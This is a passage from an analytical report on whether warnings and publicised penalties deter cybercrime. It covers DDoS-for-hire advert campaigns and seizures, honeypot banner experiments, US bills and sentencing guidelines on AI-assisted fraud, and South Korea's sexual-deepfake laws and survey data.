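Moneva and Leukfeldt also suggest why the British adverts might really have worked better. Every British advert carried a legal warning, while many of the later ones appealed to friendship or fair play. This would mean that legal warnings work better than those appeals, the opposite of what the click rates suggested. But the adverts in Finland were all about the law, and attacks there didn't fall. The British result is therefore promising but unconfirmed.

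Of the campaigns in the table, those in Norway and Denmark came closest to testing the effect of naming a punishment. The Norwegian advert about DDoS attacks mentioned prison, and the Danish advert about hacking threatened a fine, community service or prison, but neither said how long a sentence might be. Neither country had a significant fall, but Google cut the Norwegian campaign short because it believed the police had violated its advertising rules.

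The DDoS advert in Portugal warned readers that they would get a criminal record and struggle to find an internship or a job, but didn't mention prison. If exposure can hurt people more than the sentence does, as Nagin argues, this would be a clever choice for teenagers. But the adverts for different offences rotated within each country, and Portugal differs from Norway in many other ways, so a single significant result can't show that the wording mattered.

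### Closing the booters and warning their customers

Since 2022, police have combined warnings with action against booters, the sites that sell denial-of-service attacks. In December 2022, the FBI and its partners seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters. Anyone who tried to visit one found a page about the seizure and the legal status of such attacks. The NCA had also built fake booters. People who tried to open an account there got a warning instead, and police visited a few of them at home. In May 2023, police seized another 13 addresses.

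Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police choose the targets, found that attacks around the world fell by 20–40% after the first wave of seizures. The drop lasted six weeks at most, and part of it may have been the usual Christmas dip. The second wave had no clear effect. Just over half of the booters seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second wave did.

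About 653,000 internet addresses reached the warning pages, and a quarter of them visited more than one seized booter. Some of these visitors were presumably journalists or researchers, but many must have seen a police notice and then tried another booter. The data don't include visits to booters that were still working, so the true share of people who kept looking after a warning may be higher.

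The fake booters received only about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded after about a week. They were mainly meant to make customers distrust every booter, since the police might be running any of them. This resembles the unpredictable policing that Tom Baker and his colleagues recommended, because customers know that buying an attack is a crime but not whether the seller is a police officer. Vu and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of this tactic from that of the seizures.

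They did find that people's beliefs had changed. Five years earlier, users of a popular hacking forum had mostly mocked the British police for their lack of skill. By 2023, some were discussing their fear of arrest, and few still claimed that booters were legal. Yet the number of attacks had recovered within weeks.

If the British adverts worked in 2018 by correcting the mistaken belief that booters were legal, repeating them would probably have less effect. Most potential customers would already know the law, and those still interested in buying would be the ones who didn't care. This could help explain why the adverts of 2021 and 2022 had no clear effect. But this is a guess, because forum posts come from a small and talkative minority, and nobody surveyed the people who saw the adverts.

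The police have moved towards warning people by name. In October 2021 the Dutch police wrote to 29 customers of a booter that had closed. The Record's *Dutch police send warning letters to customers of DDoS booter service* quotes the letter, which told customers that they were now in a police database and that this was their "final warning". If they offended again, they could expect prosecution, a conviction, a criminal record and the loss of their computer.

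This letter gave much more information than the adverts did. The recipient learned that the police knew what he had done and where he lived, which should raise his estimate of the chance of punishment. He also learned what kinds of punishment to expect, though the quoted text doesn't mention prison.

In a similar but far larger operation in April 2026, police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to people they had identified as booter users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports that they also took down 53 web addresses and made four arrests. A recipient who saw these figures in the news could conclude that the police know who he is but are unlikely to arrest him. The slogan, *DDoS is not a game. It's a crime!*, which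 PC Gamer used as a headline, again conveys only that the act is illegal.

In *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023) asked people in the UK how they had responded to personal warnings. They wrote to 182 people who had received a police visit or letter or attended a workshop, and 23 completed the survey. Of the 20 who answered questions about their later behaviour, 14 reported no further offences, and nobody reported offending more than before.

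Twelve of the 23 felt they were now more likely to be caught. But Bada and colleagues found no sign that beliefs about the chance of getting caught or the severity of the punishment had deterred anyone. Some said they had stopped because of the harm they had caused or because they had learned that what they were doing was illegal. One wrote that he hadn't known the authorities could confiscate his profits and restrict his use of computers, or how much a criminal record would damage his job prospects. Others had stopped because they grew up, including one who had stopped years before the police arrived.

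This is weak evidence. Someone who is still attacking websites has good reason not to answer a questionnaire about it, and with only 23 people the study could easily have missed a real effect of fear. Teenagers also often give up this kind of offence on their own. Bada and colleagues recommend a randomised trial, and the 75,000 warnings of 2026 were a good opportunity for one. The police could have delayed half of the letters by a few months and compared the two groups in the meantime.

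### Warnings to intruders on decoy computers

Researchers have run randomised experiments on another group, people who break into computers. They set up a decoy computer that is easy to enter, show a warning banner to a random selection of intruders, and record what each intruder does next. The banners typically warn that someone is monitoring the system or that unauthorised access is subject to legal penalties.

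In the best-known of these experiments, which David Maimon and colleagues published in 2014, the banner didn't make intruders less likely to come back, but it did shorten their visits. Moneva and colleagues review the later trials, and the results are mixed:

- **Repeat intrusions:** two later studies also found no effect, and a third found a very small one.
- **Length of visits:** one replication again found shorter visits, but a later study disputed the finding.
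- **Activity inside the computer:** some banners reduced some kinds of commands, and others changed nothing.

A shorter visit could still be a form of deterrence. Criminologists use the term "restrictive deterrence" when offenders continue but commit fewer or less serious offences, or spend less time on them, to reduce their risk. For example, a burglar might spend five minutes in a house instead of twenty. Shorter visits may help a computer's owner somewhat, although a skilled intruder can do a lot of damage in a few minutes.

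The more serious problem is that many of the intruders may have been bots, automated programs that criminals use to try passwords on thousands of computers. A warning can't deter a bot. Suppose that nine in ten intruders are bots and that the banner scares off half of the humans. Intrusions then fall by only 5%, which an experiment could easily miss. The lack of an effect on repeat intrusions is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to warnings.

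The shorter visits are also hard to interpret, because a banner adds unexpected text to the computer's reply, which might confuse a badly written bot and end its visit early. Neither result is good evidence about deterrence unless researchers can separate people from bots.

### Warnings at a decoy pornography site

Jeremy Prichard and colleagues avoided much of this problem in a 2021 experiment by studying a different kind of behaviour. They advertised a fake website for "barely legal" pornography, a genre that presents its performers as only just adults. About 1.4% of the people who saw the adverts clicked on them, and some of those who clicked saw a warning before they could enter the site. Moneva and Leukfeldt report that some of the warnings halved the number of visits.

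This is a much larger effect than anyone has shown for intruders on decoy computers, possibly for several reasons. The visitor had not yet done what he came to do, while an intruder sees the banner after he has broken in. The visitor also lost almost nothing by leaving, since he could find other pornography in seconds. And the genre's name could make him doubt that the material was legal. A man who isn't sure whether he is about to break the law can learn a lot from a warning, but an intruder who has just guessed a stranger's password already knows he doesn't have permission.

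The experiment measured only whether people entered one site on one occasion. Some of those who turned back may have gone to another site that had no warning, as many booter customers did after the seizures. Still, the experiment is the clearest sign in this research that a short warning can stop people if it appears just before they act.

A man planning a voice-cloning fraud already knows that it is a crime, so he would learn nothing from a warning that says so, though he might from a warning that somebody is watching. Most searches for ways to clone a voice are innocent, so an advert next to the results would mostly reach podcasters and hobbyists. A warning inside the AI product could appear much closer to the offence.

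### Would it help to name the sentence?

None of these studies isolates the effect of telling people what sentence they face. The British adverts conveyed that the act was illegal, the decoy computers displayed warnings of monitoring or unspecified penalties, and the Dutch letters listed kinds of punishment. A few adverts in Denmark and Norway mentioned prison, but not how long the sentence would be. People in those countries also saw adverts that didn't mention prison, and the researchers could count attacks only on each country as a whole, so they couldn't separate the effect of mentioning prison.

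News about real sentences offers some indirect evidence. Collier and colleagues looked for periods between June 2016 and April 2019 when attacks fell well below the expected level, and matched them with events. Several courts sentenced people who had run booters or built attack tools during this time:

| Case | Sentence | Attacks worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Titaniumstresser, April 2017 | 24 months in custody, later cut to 21 | No significant fall |
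| vDOS, December 2017 | 16 months, suspended | Down 24% for three weeks |
| LizardStresser, March 2018 | Three months in prison | No significant fall |
| Mirai, October 2018 | Six months' home confinement and $8.6 million in restitution | Down 40% for eight weeks |

Attacks fell after the two cases in which nobody went to prison. If potential customers had been weighing the length of the sentence, the largest fall should have followed the Titaniumstresser case instead. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about sentences has no consistent effect. They also note that other events may have disrupted the market at the time of the Mirai case. Because they started from the falls and then looked for causes, some of the matches may be coincidences. The defendants were also suppliers, so a teenager who bought a single attack had little reason to expect the same sentence.

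A direct test would be fairly simple. The NCA has already built several fake booters. The police could buy adverts for such a site and randomly show each visitor one of two warnings. One would read "DDoS attacks are illegal" and the other "DDoS attacks are illegal and can bring up to ten years in prison". Researchers would then count how many people in each group still tried to open an account.

If half of those who saw the plain warning carried on, the trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect a fall to 45%. The Dutch adverts attracted more clicks than that in 14 weeks, and at about €2 a click the trial would cost less than €10,000. It would measure only whether people tried to open an account, and some might go to another booter. But people shown the longer warning would read the penalty seconds before deciding, so if it made no difference, there would be little reason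 to expect much from announcing the same penalty on television.

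## Longer sentences for fraud committed with AI: the American bills and guidelines

In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then second-in-command at the US Justice Department, said in a speech at the University of Oxford that prosecutors would seek "stiffer sentences" for offences that the misuse of AI had made significantly more dangerous. The published text, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, compares AI to a gun. American courts punish crimes more severely when the offender uses a firearm, because guns make crimes more dangerous, and Monaco argued that AI can do the same. She expected the policy to "deepen accountability and exert deterrence".

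The comparison with guns may support harsher sentences on grounds of fairness, but it does little to show that they deter. Nagin gives longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, as one example of a penalty that had no apparent effect.

Few voice-cloning fraudsters can have attended Monaco's speech at Oxford. Three weeks later she repeated the warning to white-collar lawyers in San Francisco, and SecurityWeek's *Justice Department Beefs up Focus on Artificial Intelligence Enforcement* describes her remarks as a way to put business leaders on notice. She added that prosecutors who assess a company's compliance programme would consider how well it manages the risk of AI misuse. The lawyers were a better audience because companies pay them to pass on such warnings, so a trader who is thinking of using AI to manipulate a market may hear about it from his employer. A fraudster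 who phones grandmothers from his flat has no compliance officer to tell him.

Neither speech specified how much longer the sentences would be. A commentary published on JD Supra, a website where law firms publish articles, criticized the Oxford speech for giving little guidance on how the policy would work or whether the courts would accept it.

In July 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice asked the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, for a sentencing enhancement that would apply whenever a defendant had used AI to prepare an offence, commit it or avoid arrest. The enhancement would cover every federal crime, even if using the AI took no skill. The Department wrote that this would "send a valuable early signal" to people who exploit the technology.

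In the same letter, the Department asked the Commission to raise the penalties for fentanyl and then issue a public service announcement about the increase, "so as to amplify the deterrent effect". The Department evidently understood that changing the guidelines doesn't by itself inform drug dealers. For AI it asked only for a change in the guidelines, so mainly people who read them would have learned of it.

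The Commission has not created the enhancement. Few fraudsters could have learned of the policy from someone punished under it, as the French co-defendants did, because criminal charges involving the use of AI were still "scant" in August 2024, according to Law360's *DOJ Gets Crash Course In AI As Attys Brace For Crackdown* (2024). Monaco left office in January 2025, and her speech is now in the Department's web archive under a notice that the information may be outdated. A fraudster who looked it up could not tell from that page whether the policy still applied.

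### The AI Fraud Deterrence Act

In November 2025, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its stated purpose is to increase penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. The bill cites cases in which someone imitated the voices of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in calls to senators, governors and foreign ministers.

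The bill would add a clause about AI to several existing offences. Here is how the maximum penalties would change:

| Offence | Maximum now | Maximum with AI under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Mail or wire fraud | 20 years, $250,000 | 20 years, $1 million |
| Bank fraud | 30 years, $1 million | 30 years, $2 million |
| Most money laundering | 20 years, $500,000 or twice the sum laundered | 20 years, $1 million or three times the sum |
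| Laundering money supplied in a police sting | 20 years, $250,000 | 20 years, $250,000 |
| Impersonating a federal official | 3 years, $250,000 | 3 years, $1 million |

The bill would leave every maximum prison sentence unchanged, since its 20-year and 30-year terms are already in the law. It would raise the fines, except the one for laundering money in a police sting.

The higher fines matter less than they seem to, because federal courts can already fine an offender up to twice what he gained or his victims lost. Someone who stole more than $500,000 already risks a fine of over $1 million. For someone who stole $300,000, the maximum would rise from $600,000 to $1 million, but he may be unable to pay either amount if he has spent the money.

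Parts of the bill also don't do what its title suggests. Mail and wire fraud carry a higher maximum, 30 years and $1 million, when the fraud affects a bank or involves disaster relief. The bill would double that fine whether or not the offender used AI. Its new clause also sets a 20-year maximum for wire fraud with AI, without an exception for cases that affect banks. A defendant who had used AI in such a case could argue that his maximum had fallen from 30 years to 20, and the principle of lenity would help him. Prosecutors could often avoid this problem by charging him with bank fraud instead.

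Dunn said the bill "strengthens penalties", and two news reports republished by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu went further. *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025) said the bill would raise maximum prison terms as well as fines. *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025), from NBC News, gave the maximum sentence for wire fraud with AI as 30 years, but the bill sets it at 20. Anyone who relied on these reports would have overestimated the change, much as French television viewers did in 2007.

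The bill covers any fraud committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence" and sets no minimum for how much the AI has to help. A scammer who asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in his emails would probably qualify. As companies build AI into ordinary software, nearly every fraud will involve it. A penalty for AI fraud would then raise fines for fraud in general. Monaco's version avoids this, at least on paper, because it covers only crimes that AI makes significantly more dangerous.

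There is a reasonable argument for punishing AI fraud more than other fraud. Even if an extra penalty doesn't persuade a fraudster to give up fraud, it might persuade him to give up AI. Fewer people will believe him if he has to call in his own voice instead of a cloned one. But he must know about the extra penalty and expect it to outweigh what he gains from the cloned voice. If the penalty applies to any use of AI, he would also have to write his emails without AI to avoid it.

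The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Lieu and Dunn introduced it.

### The AI Fraud Accountability Act

In March 2026 Tim Sheehy, a Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would create a new offence of using a "digital impersonation" to pose as someone else with intent to defraud. The fake voice or video must be realistic enough that a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real one, and the person it depicts can be real or imaginary. The maximum sentence would be three years, and the court would also have to confiscate the proceeds and any equipment the offender used.

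The bill plainly covers a man who defrauds a grandmother by using AI to imitate her grandson's voice. But he is already committing wire fraud, which carries a maximum sentence nearly seven times as long as the bill's. Prosecutors could still charge him with wire fraud, so the bill would give them an additional, lighter charge. That might help them negotiate guilty pleas, but it doesn't obviously increase the longest sentence he could get.

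The bill's supporters describe it as a warning to criminals. Rep. Vern Buchanan, who introduced the House version with Darren Soto, promises in his office's press release, *Legislation Modernizes Federal Law to Protect Americans from Digital Fraud*, that "if you use AI to defraud Americans, you will be prosecuted". AARP, which represents older Americans, expects the Act to send "a clear message" that such criminals will face serious consequences. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that lawmakers wrote today's fraud statutes before ordinary people could copy a voice in minutes on a home computer, and that the Act would close the gap.

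Monaco took a different view of existing law at Oxford, where she said that identity theft using AI is still identity theft. She was right about voice-cloning fraud, because cloning a voice to steal money has always been illegal, though the Act may close gaps elsewhere.

Buchanan's promise is about certainty, which would be a better deterrent than a longer sentence if he could keep it. No statute can ensure that the police find the caller. The Act does contain some measures that might help:

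- American courts could try people who commit the offence abroad.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, would list the ten countries where most of these frauds originate and could make agreements with them on enforcement.
- The attorney general would review existing agreements with police forces in those countries.
- A working group of officials, companies and scientists would recommend ways to detect and trace fake voices and videos.

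These measures are modest, since the Act doesn't oblige any foreign government to cooperate, but they could do more than the new offence to deter a caller in another country. If they led to arrests, other fraudsters might hear about the arrests even if they didn't know about the Act.

At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page for the Senate bill, the *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, still listed it as "Introduced". The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and the sponsors have to reintroduce it.

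### "Advanced or emerging technologies"

A statutory maximum rarely determines a federal offender's sentence. Judges start from the sentencing guidelines, which *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* (Stewart Bishop, 2026) describes as essentially a mathematical formula. Each offence has a starting level. Some features of the crime, such as a large loss, add levels, and a guilty plea subtracts some. A table then converts the final level and the offender's criminal record into a range of months. The judge has to consider that range but can go above or below it.

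The fraud guideline adds two levels if the offender used "sophisticated means", which it defines as especially complex or intricate conduct, such as hiding money in shell companies. In December 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025) proposed redefining the term as anything that made an offence more complex than is typical for its kind, including the use of "advanced or emerging technologies". The Commission asked for comments on whether to count only uses of these technologies that are unusual among ordinary people. It also offered the option of applying the enhancement to all federal crimes, after the Justice Department asked it to consider a broader rule.

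This was much narrower than the AI enhancement that the Department had requested in 2024. A man who uploads a recording to a voice-cloning website and types what he wants the voice to say is using the product as other customers do, so under the proposed limit he could argue that his use was ordinary. And if most grandparent scams come to involve a cloned voice, the voice will no longer make his fraud more complex than a typical one. The Commission had received complaints that courts were already applying the existing enhancement to commonplace technology.

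In its *Comments to the US Sentencing Commission on Proposed 2025-2026 Amendments* (2026), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) objected that nobody has established how complex a typical fraud is, so each judge would have to guess. It added that judges and defendants might disagree about which technologies are new, since the average federal judge is about 68 and the median defendant sent to prison is 35. It also argued that an unusual use of technology may show that an offender is creative but doesn't make him more culpable.

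The association also objected to the existing enhancement's effect on small frauds, because it raises any offence below level 12 to that level. A first offender who stole less than $6,500 might otherwise have a range of zero to six months, with a good chance of probation. If he used sophisticated means, his range becomes 10 to 16 months.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise, accepted longer sentences where sophistication makes a fraud larger or harder to detect, but its *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) objected to the wording about technology. The foundation argued that if the Commission was aiming at AI, it should name AI and explain why AI makes a difference. Otherwise, it warned, a judge might add time because a fraudster drove a newly fuel-efficient car.

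The point about detection is the best argument for an AI enhancement. In Becker's model, the expected punishment is the chance of punishment multiplied by the sentence. If using a cloned voice cuts a fraudster's chance of punishment from 2% to 1%, his sentence has to double to keep the expected punishment the same. Two extra levels usually lengthen a sentence by only about a quarter, so this enhancement would offset a small part of that drop.

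On 16 April 2026 the Commission voted on its amendments for the year and did not adopt the new definition. The old definition remains in force, and courts can still apply it to an especially elaborate fraud that uses AI.

The Commission adjusted the guidelines for inflation, which lowered the recommended sentence for many frauds while members of Congress were promising serious consequences for AI fraud. Bishop reports that a loss of more than $550,000 used to add 14 levels, but since 1 November 2026 the threshold has been $750,000.

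### AI as an aggravating factor in Italy and Russia

Italy has already done what the Justice Department asked for. Its AI law of September 2025 made the use of AI an aggravating factor for crimes in general. The factor applies if the AI was an insidious means of committing the offence, made the offence harder to defend against or worsened its consequences. An ordinary aggravating factor in Italy can increase a sentence by up to a third.

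*ИИ станет отягчающим фактором* ("AI will become an aggravating factor") (Antipov, July 2026) reports that Russia's Investigative Committee has drafted a similar rule covering all information technology. The committee's chairman, Alexander Bastrykin, wants the rule to apply where the technology was the main means of committing the crime or greatly multiplied the harm, but not whenever an offender used a smartphone. He argued that Russian law needs a universal provision, partly because it would help prevent crime.

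Both rules are better targeted than the American bill that covers any "assistance" from AI. But they leave a lot to the judge, so even an offender who had read them would struggle to predict how much longer his sentence would be.

### What a voice-cloning fraudster would probably get

Suppose a man with no criminal record uses a cloned voice to steal $300,000, and a federal court convicts him of wire fraud. His offense level under the sentencing guidelines starts at 7 and rises with the size of the loss. Before November 2026, a loss of more than $150,000 added 10 levels and a loss of more than $250,000 added 12. If the Commission raised those thresholds in the same proportion as the one Bishop reports, they are now about $205,000 and $340,000, so the $300,000 loss adds 10 levels instead of 12.

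That puts him at level 17, with a range of 24 to 30 months. In October 2026 he would have been at level 19, with a range of 30 to 37 months. Pleading guilty normally takes off three levels, which lowers the current range to 15 to 21 months.

The sentence also depends on the victim. A first offender who defrauded a large company by imitating its chief executive on the phone to a clerk would usually get another two levels off. If he took a grandmother's life savings instead, he would probably lose that reduction. He would also get two extra levels because she was vulnerable and two more because the loss caused her substantial hardship.

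| Case | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Company, guilty plea | 7 + 10 − 3 − 2 = 12 | 10–16 months |
| Grandmother, guilty plea | 7 + 10 + 4 − 3 = 18 | 27–33 months |
| Grandmother, guilty plea, sophisticated means | 7 + 10 + 4 + 2 − 3 = 20 | 33–41 months |
| Grandmother, trial, sophisticated means | 7 + 10 + 4 + 2 = 23 | 46–57 months |
| Statutory maximum for wire fraud | | 240 months |

The actual sentence could well be lower. NACDL reports that in 2024 judges went below the guideline range in 56.2% of economic crime cases and above it in 2.3%. When they used their discretion to go lower, they cut the sentence by 57% on average.

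The sentence could also be higher, because a separate federal law adds a mandatory two years for using another person's identity to commit fraud. Imitating a real grandson by name and voice probably qualifies. With that charge, the man who defrauded the grandmother and pleaded guilty would face 51 to 57 months, still less than a quarter of the maximum for wire fraud. The two extra years apply with or without AI, so American law already has a severe enhancement for this kind of impersonation.

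The AI Fraud Deterrence Act wouldn't change any of the ranges in the table, because it doesn't change prison terms or instruct the Commission to change the guidelines. An AI enhancement of the kind the Justice Department wanted would change them. If it added two levels, the man who pleaded guilty to robbing the grandmother would get at least six more months. But if he thinks his chance of being punished is 2%, six extra months add less than four days to the punishment he expects, which is unlikely to make him turn down $300,000 even if he knows about the enhancement.

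### The maximum or the likely sentence?

A notice about the penalty for wire fraud could accurately state either the maximum of 20 years in prison or the usual sentence, which is about two and a half years for a first offender who takes $300,000 from an elderly person and pleads guilty. News reports on the AI Fraud Deterrence Act gave only the maximums, which are easier to find and fit in a headline.

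If someone puts his chance of punishment at 2%, the 20-year maximum amounts to an average of about 146 days in prison, and the usual two and a half years to about 18 days. Publishing the maximum would therefore make the threat about eight times as large for someone who mistakes it for the usual sentence, as a beginner might.

Publishing the likely sentence would strengthen the threat only for people who had guessed a lower one, and the likely sentence is hard to work out. The guidelines are public, but to use them a fraudster would have to know how much he was going to steal, find the current loss table, and predict whether a judge would consider his victim vulnerable and his methods sophisticated. A government that wanted to publish likely sentences would have to calculate them for a few typical cases and update them whenever the Commission changed the loss table.

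The AI Fraud Accountability Act would set a maximum of three years, which is close to what a first offender would probably get for defrauding a grandmother. That makes it a far more accurate forecast than the 20-year maximum for wire fraud. But someone who saw both figures might wrongly conclude that fraud with AI is the less serious crime. Prosecutors could still charge him with wire fraud, but there would be no room to explain this on a poster that gives only one number.

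## Sexual deepfakes: new offences and what young users know of them

Publicity has a better chance of deterring sexual deepfakes than AI fraud, because it can tell people that the act is a crime. A sexual deepfake is an AI-generated image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. Many countries have only recently passed laws against them, and in South Korea most suspects are teenagers. A man who robs a grandmother with a cloned voice knows that he is committing a crime, but a 14-year-old boy who uses an app to make a naked picture of a classmate may not.

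South Korea has tried this on a national scale. In August 2024, news broke of Telegram chat rooms whose members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew. By the end of the year, parliament had rewritten the law, the police had run a crackdown, and the government had ordered special lessons in schools.

### What the Korean law punishes

South Korea already punished people for making a sexual deepfake, but only if they intended to distribute it, as CBS News reported when the National Assembly passed the new law in September 2024. A boy who made one and kept it on his phone was outside that offence, and so was a friend who looked at it. The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* and the same paper's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials... Punishment Even for Possession* describe what changed:

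| Act | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making or sharing | Up to 5 years, if the maker meant to distribute it | Up to 7 years, whatever the maker intended |
| Sharing for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Buying, storing, possessing or viewing | No specific offence | Up to 3 years, or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,600) |
| Using a deepfake to threaten someone | No specific offence | At least 1 year |

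A schoolboy can learn little from the seven-year maximum about what would happen to him. Children under 14 can't receive a criminal sentence in South Korea, and they made up 94 of the 573 suspects in The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*, which covers cases up to November 2024. In July 2026 police caught eight boys who had made and shared deepfakes of girls at their middle school. Police referred the four who were at least 14 to prosecutors and the four younger ones to a juvenile court, according to 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun) in *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026).

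The penalty can also exceed seven years. If the victim is a minor, as a classmate usually is, prosecutors may be able to use the much harsher law on child sexual exploitation material. A pupil would therefore need a lawyer to work out what penalty he risked.

### What the schools told their pupils

In late August 2024, before the law changed, education authorities sent urgent notices to schools. They warned that making deepfakes is a serious offence, not just curiosity, and the education ministry added that offenders could be expelled, according to The Korea Times (2024). In November the government promised more compulsory lessons on digital sex crimes, along with videos featuring celebrities popular with teenagers, ABC News reported. The ministry held two weeks of special lessons in December.

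Unlike the French government, which had left people to learn about its minimum sentences from the news, the Korean government delivered its message in schools, which teenagers have to attend. But pupils also learn from how their schools punish other pupils. In October 2024, Lee and Choi reported in *Gov't claims aside, students receive slaps on wrist for deepfake porn* that schools had punished offenders lightly despite the official warnings. A pupil who had seen this happen had some reason to discount the warnings of expulsion.

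### Why recorded cases rose

The police began their crackdown on 28 August 2024. Here is roughly how many deepfake cases they recorded per day before and after it:

| Period | Cases per day |
|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | 0.5 |
| 2024, before the crackdown | 1.9 |
| 7–13 September 2024 | 17.6 |
| 18–25 October 2024 | 2.9 |
| January to October 2025 | 5.3 |
| January to October 2026 | 3.9 |

The first row comes from the 527 cases in The Star's *Police* (2024). The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* gives the rate before the crackdown, and The Korea Times (2024) gives the two weekly rates. The last two rows are calculated from police totals in 김 (Kim, 2026), *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*.

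Reports rose about ninefold within two weeks of the start of the crackdown, probably because victims who had kept quiet, or had only just learned of images made months earlier, went to the police. A ninefold rise in the number of boys making deepfakes seems unlikely while the whole country was condemning the practice. Parliament hadn't yet passed the new law, so the law can't have caused the jump.

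A new law can itself raise the number of recorded crimes, because the figures now include acts that were previously legal. In November 2025 the police attributed a 48% rise in arrests for online sex crimes over a year in part to the wider law and better AI tools, according to The Korea Herald.

Suppose people commit 10,000 of these offences a year and victims report 5% of them, so the police record 500. A new law and a national scandal then cut offending by a fifth, to 8,000, but victims now report 15%. The police record 1,200 cases, so the law appears to have increased offending. Two years later the scandal has faded and victims report only 10%. The police record 800 cases, a fall of a third, although people still commit 8,000 offences a year.

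### Did offending fall in 2026?

The police recorded 1,176 deepfake cases in the first ten months of 2026, just over a quarter fewer than the 1,603 in the same months of 2025. Kim reports that the police credit tougher penalties and the government-wide response for the fall.

That may be partly right, but the timing doesn't favour the penalties as the explanation. They were in force throughout 2025, when the police recorded far more cases per day than in early 2024. The policing changed between the two periods. Since June 2025, Korean police have been able to work undercover in cases with adult victims as well as children (장 [Jang], 2026, *성착취물 유포·시청 등 1506명 검거…위장수사 246% 늘었다*). They opened 879 undercover investigations in the crackdown that ended in October 2026, more than three times as many as the year before, and arrested 877 people through them. If deterrence reduced offending, the fear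 of getting caught could well be the reason.

Undercover policing finds offences that nobody has reported, which should raise the recorded number. If the number falls anyway, that is better evidence of a real decline than a fall under ordinary policing would be.

The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that the Korean media regulator received 23,109 sexual deepfakes for review in 2024, 15,808 in 2025, and 17,378 in the first eight months of 2026. In contrast to the fall in police cases, the monthly rate in 2026 was about 65% higher than in 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean there were more offenders, since one man can make thousands of videos and websites abroad can repost old ones. People may also have been looking harder, as police requests to remove material or help victims rose by 49% in the six months to May. Still, anyone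 who cites the fall in police cases as proof that the penalties worked should also explain the increase in videos.

### Did pupils know that it was a crime?

Cho Seung-no, who leads a team of cybercrime investigators in Seoul, thinks many offenders don't understand how serious the offence is. *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026) describes a forum where he said that young suspects often tell the police they hadn't understood this. Suspects have an obvious motive for saying so, and someone can know that an act is illegal without thinking it serious. Still, Cho was speaking two years after the notices to schools, so if he is right, the message hadn't reached everyone.

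In November 2024, the education ministry surveyed 2,145 middle and high school pupils. The Asia Business Daily's *Teenagers Who Answered "Deepfake Is a Crime" Cited 'Joke' as the Cause* reports that 89.4% of them agreed that making illegal deepfakes is a crime that should be punished. Among boys, 83.3% agreed and 15.5% said they didn't know.

Ignorance of the law could still be the problem, because very few pupils make deepfakes. South Korea has about 1.3 million boys in middle and high school, so the 15.5% who didn't know number about 200,000, while the police identified 895 teenage suspects in deepfake cases in the year to October 2025. All of those suspects could have come from the group who didn't know. We can't tell from the survey, because pupils weren't asked whether they had made a deepfake. The survey also took place after three months of constant news coverage, and there was no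 earlier one to compare it with.

The ministry also asked why pupils thought such crimes happened in schools. They could choose several answers:

| Reason | Share of pupils |
|---|---|
| As a prank | 54.8% |
| Sexual curiosity | 49.3% |
| They think they won't get caught | 44.1% |
| The punishment is weak even if they do | 38.2% |
| They don't think it is seriously wrong | 31.4% |

The pupils were guessing about other people's reasons, though they probably know their classmates better than the ministry does. The survey didn't list ignorance of the law as a reason, so we can't tell how many pupils would have chosen it. More pupils blamed the expectation of getting away with it than weak punishment, as most research on deterrence would predict.

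Some offenders know the law. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) reports that Korean police arrested one of their own officers in September 2026. They allege that he used AI to make more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew, over more than two years while serving as an officer. If the allegation is true, he would have learned nothing new from a poster about the law.

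### People who make the images in other countries

Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, including South Korea and the United States, for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). Most knew little about deepfake pornography but considered it harmful once they understood what it was. About 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% admitted to making it, sharing it or similar behaviour. Both figures may be too low, since victims may never find out that an image exists and offenders may not admit what they did.

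In the survey, people in countries with specific laws also admitted to offending, so such laws don't stop everyone. Umbach and colleagues infer that the laws are inadequate to deter, but this doesn't follow. People commit burglary in every country that bans it, and the bans may still prevent a great deal of it. To judge the laws, one would have to compare offending with and without them, and the survey offers few offenders to compare, since 1.8% of 16,000 is only about 290 people, or some 29 per country.

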